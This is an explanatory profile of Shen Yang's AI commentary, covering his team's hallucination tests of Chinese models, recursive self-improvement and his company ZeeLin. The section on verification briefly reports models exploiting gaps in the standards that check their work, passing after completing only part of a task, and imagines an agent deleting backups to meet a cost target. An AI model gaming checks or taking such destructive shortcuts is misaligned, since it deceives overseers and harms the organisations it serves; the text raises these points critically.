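The biggest gap in the early guides is agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with other software. By February 2026, Lin Ziyu's public lectures on language models at Xiamen University had a separate part on them. The working mother in Tao's example was supposed to have DeepSeek order craft materials and restock the milk, which an ordinary chat window could not do in early 2025. An agent with access to her accounts can do this, so she now has to specify what it may buy and how much it may spend. Xiang's long framework for R1 is more useful for that than the short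 prompts because it has sections on decision rights and safety limits.

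## Commentator and company scientist: what he says about AI, 2023 to 2026

Shen addresses the public through the press and Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site. In 2024 and 2025 his account name was @新媒沈阳 ("New Media Shen Yang"), and his team put it on the covers of its reports beside the names of his two Tsinghua departments. In October 2026 he asked readers to write to him at @清新研究, the name of his research team.

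Shen's team is much larger than a professor's usual research group. In 清华大学's *AIGC发展研究* (2024), a report on AI-generated content, the team counted nearly 800 core members. Just over 20 did academic research, while more than 600 worked on the industrial side, in AI, the metaverse and robotics. The report also lists Shen as a professor in the College of AI, so he held that post by September 2024.

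China Daily has mostly asked him practical questions, such as how he made his prize-winning story and what the DeepSeek guides were for. He told Zou in February 2025 that reasoning models understood people's intentions much better than before, but people still had to state clearly what they wanted. He also expressed a general hope that users would learn to make responsible choices.

Xinzhiyuan (新智元), a Chinese outlet that covers AI, ran a headline in June 2026 describing Shen as driving AI to become a self-evolving "new species". In October it asked whether signing things would be the only right left to people.

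### Measuring hallucination

The team's most concrete work on the risks of generative AI is *DeepSeek与AI幻觉* ("DeepSeek and AI hallucination"), which dates from February 2025, the same month as the 104-page DeepSeek manual. In it, 张 (2025), a postdoctoral researcher, tested how often four Chinese models made things up.

张 counts both factual errors and failures to answer the question as hallucination. Suppose a person with diabetes asks whether honey can replace sugar. A reply that it can, because honey steadies blood sugar, is factually wrong. A reply about the benefits of the vitamins in honey may be accurate, but it doesn't answer the question.

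The first test used 100 randomly generated prompts that imitated everyday requests. The second used 300 factual questions on health, science, history, culture, music and other subjects. People marked the answers and cross-checked the marks. 张 repeated both tests on the DeepSeek models with web search switched on.

| Model | Everyday prompts | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 2% | 29.67% |
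| DeepSeek V3 with web search | 0% | 24.67% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3% | 22.33% |
| DeepSeek R1 with web search | 0% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-Max (Alibaba) | 2% | 27.67% |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 0% | 19% |

The everyday error rates are low, but V3 got 89 of the 300 factual questions wrong, and even Doubao got 57 wrong. Some of these were trick questions, so a typical user would probably see fewer errors. One asked why Li Kui wrecked Mount Wutai in the classic novel *Water Margin*, when a different character did that. Doubao corrected the question, while the other three models made up a motive.

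Some of the gaps are too small to rank the models. R1 made ten more errors than Doubao on the 300 questions, which could be chance, and the result of the everyday test depended on two or three answers. 张 doesn't say how many people marked the answers or how often they disagreed.

Web search helped less than one might expect. V3 still got 74 of the factual questions wrong with it.

The slides are at their best on reasoning. R1 reasons before it answers and did better than V3 on facts, but 张 cites a test by the company Vectara in which R1 hallucinated in 14.3 percent of summaries and V3 in 3.9 percent. 张 explains this by saying that reasoning can catch a contradiction but can also add a connection that merely sounds right. For example, a model given the fact that a scientist invented something in 1990 may add that the scientist won a Nobel Prize in 1995. If that explanation is correct, R1 could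 be better than V3 at answering quiz questions but worse at summarizing contracts.

A larger test partly supports the results. In September 2025, the University of Hong Kong published a comparison of 37 Chinese and American models working in Chinese, which included questions with false facts or contradictory premises. According to HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models*, Doubao 1.5 Pro did best among the Chinese models and the DeepSeek series was relatively weak. Reasoning models generally hallucinated less than general-purpose ones. The two teams tested different sets of models, but they agree about Doubao.

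张 recommends having a second model check the first, but the team's own examples show that models can make the same mistake. Three of the four models accepted the false story about Li Kui, so a majority vote would have confirmed it. When 张 asked which song a set of lyrics came from, V3 and Doubao gave the same answer, which was wrong according to the team's key. It is more promising to ask a model to use only a named source and to say when that source has no answer, provided the user opens the source to check.

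The wider risks on Zhang's list are mostly about scale. DeepSeek was free and easy to use, so its mistakes could spread widely across the Chinese internet and end up in the training data of later models. False information could also set off a chain of errors in automated finance or industrial control. Zhang thought DeepSeek's developers had done less to align it (make it behave as intended) than the developers of closed models had, and that its openness could help people with bad intentions.

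### Work, education and regulation

Shen's clearest remarks on work come from the October interview, Xinzhiyuan's *人类最后只剩签字权？清华沈阳教授谈AI终局* (2026). He argues that modern society has depended on owners of capital needing ordinary people's labor and on escape from reality being expensive, and that AI, clean energy and robots together remove both conditions. He sees two possible outcomes. Either society folds into three separate layers, or the layers cooperate.

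The first condition matters more for jobs. Workers can bargain because an employer loses money when they leave, and they lose some of that power if a machine can replace them cheaply. How soon this happens depends on the cost of the machines, and Shen's argument holds only if all three technologies, including robots, become cheap.

A Sina repost of the interview opens with a more specific warning that the worst future for mid-level professionals is to sign for medical accidents and financial losses caused by AI. The wording is the outlet's, so it is safer to treat it as a summary than as a quotation from Shen.

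The danger is real either way. If a hospital has one radiologist approve 400 AI-read scans in an eight-hour day, the radiologist has 72 seconds for each scan and takes the blame for any mistake without having had time to find it.

Shen said that AI would force a reform of mathematics teaching. He expected AI to help experienced scholars with good judgment and young people willing to explore, and to weaken barriers based only on seniority. He offered no evidence for this. It is also unclear how young people would develop the judgment he values in experienced scholars if AI did the exercises that used to teach it.

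Few statements by him on regulating generative AI are easy to find. In 2009 he called for a law against plagiarism, and in 2022 his team wanted virtual people in the metaverse to be traceable to real people. The hallucination slides, by contrast, address a social risk with better prompts, reference databases and testing tools. 张 mentions that open models could be misused but proposes no rule for them.

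### Coding models and recursive self-improvement

By 2026 Shen's main subject was what he calls self-evolving AI, systems that use feedback to improve their own skills, data or code. Its strong form is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves the process that produces AI, and the improved system does the same. 机器之心's *AI到底能不能自己造AI？* (2026) describes the extreme case. Someone tells a system to make a better version of itself, and it develops new methods, sets up the training, checks the results and delivers a more capable successor, which repeats the process.

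The American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the term in 2008, according to the journalist 陈 (2026) in *95后清华助理教授让AI自我进化，不到半年融资4亿*. People in the industry still disagree about what it covers. Some reserve it for a system that rewrites its own training code or trains its successor. Others apply it to any AI that helps run experiments or write code. Skeptics consider it a fundraising label for the older idea of continual learning.

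Xinzhiyuan's *清华教授沈阳把AI逼成了会自己进化的「新物种」* (2026), the June interview, presents coding models as the starting point. The argument has four steps:

1. Earlier models depended on people to supply training data, design the model and tune it.
2. People do much of that work by writing code, and a coding model can write code.
3. A coding model can therefore generate better training data, design a better model, speed itself up and write the training program for its successor.
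4. Past a critical point, progress no longer depends on the time and energy of human engineers.

The first three steps are reasonable, but the fourth needs more support because training a model also takes chips, electricity and data. Chen Yongchao, an assistant professor in Shen's own college who founded a company in this field, told 陈 that computing power and high-quality data were the main bottlenecks.

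Much also depends on whether each round of improvement is as large as the last. A system that gets 10 percent better every round is more than 100 times better after 50 rounds. If the gain halves each time, from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5, the total improvement levels off at about 21 percent. In the June interview, Shen gives no reason to expect the gains to stay at the same rate.

It is also hard to tell how much of the June text is in Shen's words. Xinzhiyuan calls it a conversation but prints it mostly as continuous prose and attributes only some of the ideas to Shen. The passage on coding models, which it doesn't attribute to him, calls these models the digital body of the *logos*, the ancient Greek idea of a rational order in the universe, and garbles the name of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The October interview is in the first person, which makes it a better source for his views.

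There Shen describes a method he developed while making 140,000 AI paintings in three years, or about 128 a day. He generates many versions, compares them, keeps the best and revises. He now applies the same method to algorithms, judging the versions by experiment instead of taste. An inner loop improves the algorithm, and an outer loop improves how the team finds problems and designs experiments. He reported seven results, in fields from data compression to image recognition, and nearly fifty projects still under way. He said some had failed and that the failures were as important as the successes.

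The June interview also includes a warning about "vibe coding", in which people make software by telling an AI what they want. Videos about it had spread on Douyin, China's version of TikTok. The argument is that the public gained the power to make software on a large scale before society had built up the engineering discipline and long-term maintenance to match. This passage has no named source either, but it is one of the most sensible in the piece. A shopkeeper can make a booking app in an afternoon, but if the payment company changes its system a year later and the app stops taking deposits, the shopkeeper won't know where to look for the fault.

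Shen took his favorite example in October as support for one-person companies, but it fits the warning better. A woman with no programming background had used AI to build an app called 小森邻, which attracted 60,000 users. The app slowed down when it had to draw 60 characters and 180 relationships, until her team cut the drawing time from 138–182 milliseconds to 18–19. By then she had brought in a professional programmer. Shen's example of a single person doing everything was He Jing, an associate professor at Beihang University who was running an AI research platform. One-person companies seem most plausible when the one person can also do the engineering.

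### Trusting results that nobody understands

Xinzhiyuan credits Shen with the most useful idea in the June interview, "unexplainable but verifiable" innovation. An AI system may reach a result in a way no person can follow, but people can still set and run a test and give limited trust to whatever passes. Their work then moves toward choosing problems, setting standards and explaining what the results are good for.

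In data compression, for example, a user doesn't need to understand a lossless compression program, because they can unpack each file and compare it with the original, bit by bit. Fusion simulation, another of the team's fields, is harder to check. Researchers can compare a simulation with past experiments, but they want to use it for experiments that nobody has run yet.

The strongest support for the idea comes from mathematics. In February 2025, 张 placed requests to prove an unsolved conjecture in the highest risk category for hallucination, along with medical diagnosis and stock tips. In 2026, AI systems proved major open conjectures, in some cases with versions for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. A mathematician can know that a proof checked in Lean is correct without following it, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

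Shen told Xinzhiyuan in October that the 722 mathematical manuscripts OpenAI had just released were a small part of what its system could produce, and that it could generate 70,000 at any time. One referee spending a week on each of 70,000 manuscripts would need about 1,350 years. He concluded that human checking would become the scarce resource in mathematics. The shortage should be less severe for proofs that a computer can check. The shortage would then be mainly in understanding, which he treats as a separate stage from certification, and in deciding which theorems are worth attention.

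The argument is weaker when the test is imperfect. Chen Yongchao told 陈 that models exploit gaps in the standards meant to verify their work, and that one may pass after completing only 80 percent of a task. In Xinzhiyuan's summary of Shen's view, people provide the standards and AI provides the drive to evolve. But a more capable system is better at finding gaps in those standards as well as at solving the problem, so the tests have to improve along with it.

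Many tasks have no good test, but Shen limits his claim to technical work with checkable results. The claim doesn't cover his own prize-winning story, since even the judges disagreed about how good it was.

Checking only an agent's results can also miss bad conduct. An agent told to cut a company's storage costs could meet the target by deleting the backups. Checking the bill would not reveal the deletion, but a record of the agent's reasoning might have given a warning. The June advice to worry less about complete understanding therefore suits a compression program better than an agent with access to a company's systems.

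Shen's October scheme of four checks, by AI, by people, by society and by time, answers part of this. The last two checks can expose failures that laboratory tests missed, but only after release, which is too late to protect the first patients treated using a faulty medical AI system.

### ZeeLin

As chief scientist of ZeeLin (智灵动力), Shen has a commercial interest in self-evolving AI. Xinzhiyuan discloses this role at the top of the June interview. The passage on coding models leads directly into an announcement of the company's framework, ZeeLin 0.0.6, with a link to its website.

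According to the announcement, the framework turns a request into goals and tasks that the user can follow, and revises its "skills" based on feedback. In such systems, a skill is usually a stored set of instructions for one type of job. For example, a user might have a skill for weekly reports on online opinion and have to keep telling it not to count reposts as new posts. A self-evolving framework would add that rule to the instructions. This would save the user time, but it would not change the underlying language model, so it would fall far short of a system that builds its own successor.

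Chen Yongchao makes a similar criticism of the whole approach. Chen thinks companies that improve only the interface, memory and skills are easy to replace, and that after the early gains they have to train the model itself. Chen isn't neutral, because Chen's company trains models and released one with 35 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) in October 2026. But the criticism does apply to ZeeLin 0.0.6 as its company describes it.

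ZeeLin had also begun training its own one-billion-parameter coding model for research. A model that size is cheap enough for repeated experiments but unlikely to compete with the leading coding models.

Shen argues that efficient search can help his team compete with better-funded rivals. He said in October that if others test 10,000 candidate solutions and his team needs only a few, his team can win at particular tasks with one ten-thousandth of the computing power. This overstates the saving, since testing five candidates instead of 10,000 reduces it by a factor of only 2,000. Rivals can also adopt the same shortcut once it is public.

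The June interview cites large investments elsewhere as support for the team's direction, including US$650 million for a company working on AI self-improvement, co-founded by the researcher Tian Yuandong. These investments reflect investors' hopes but are not evidence that ZeeLin's framework works, and there appears to be no independent test of the framework or the small model. It is unclear whether Shen owns shares in ZeeLin.

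Research and sales already overlapped before the interview. 张 warns readers to be suspicious of very detailed answers, such as those with invented paper titles and authors. It then closes the hallucination slides with advertisements for ZeeLin products. One is an AI tool that writes literature reviews, and 张 gives no hallucination rate for it. The final slide recommends a video channel about using AI to win customers.
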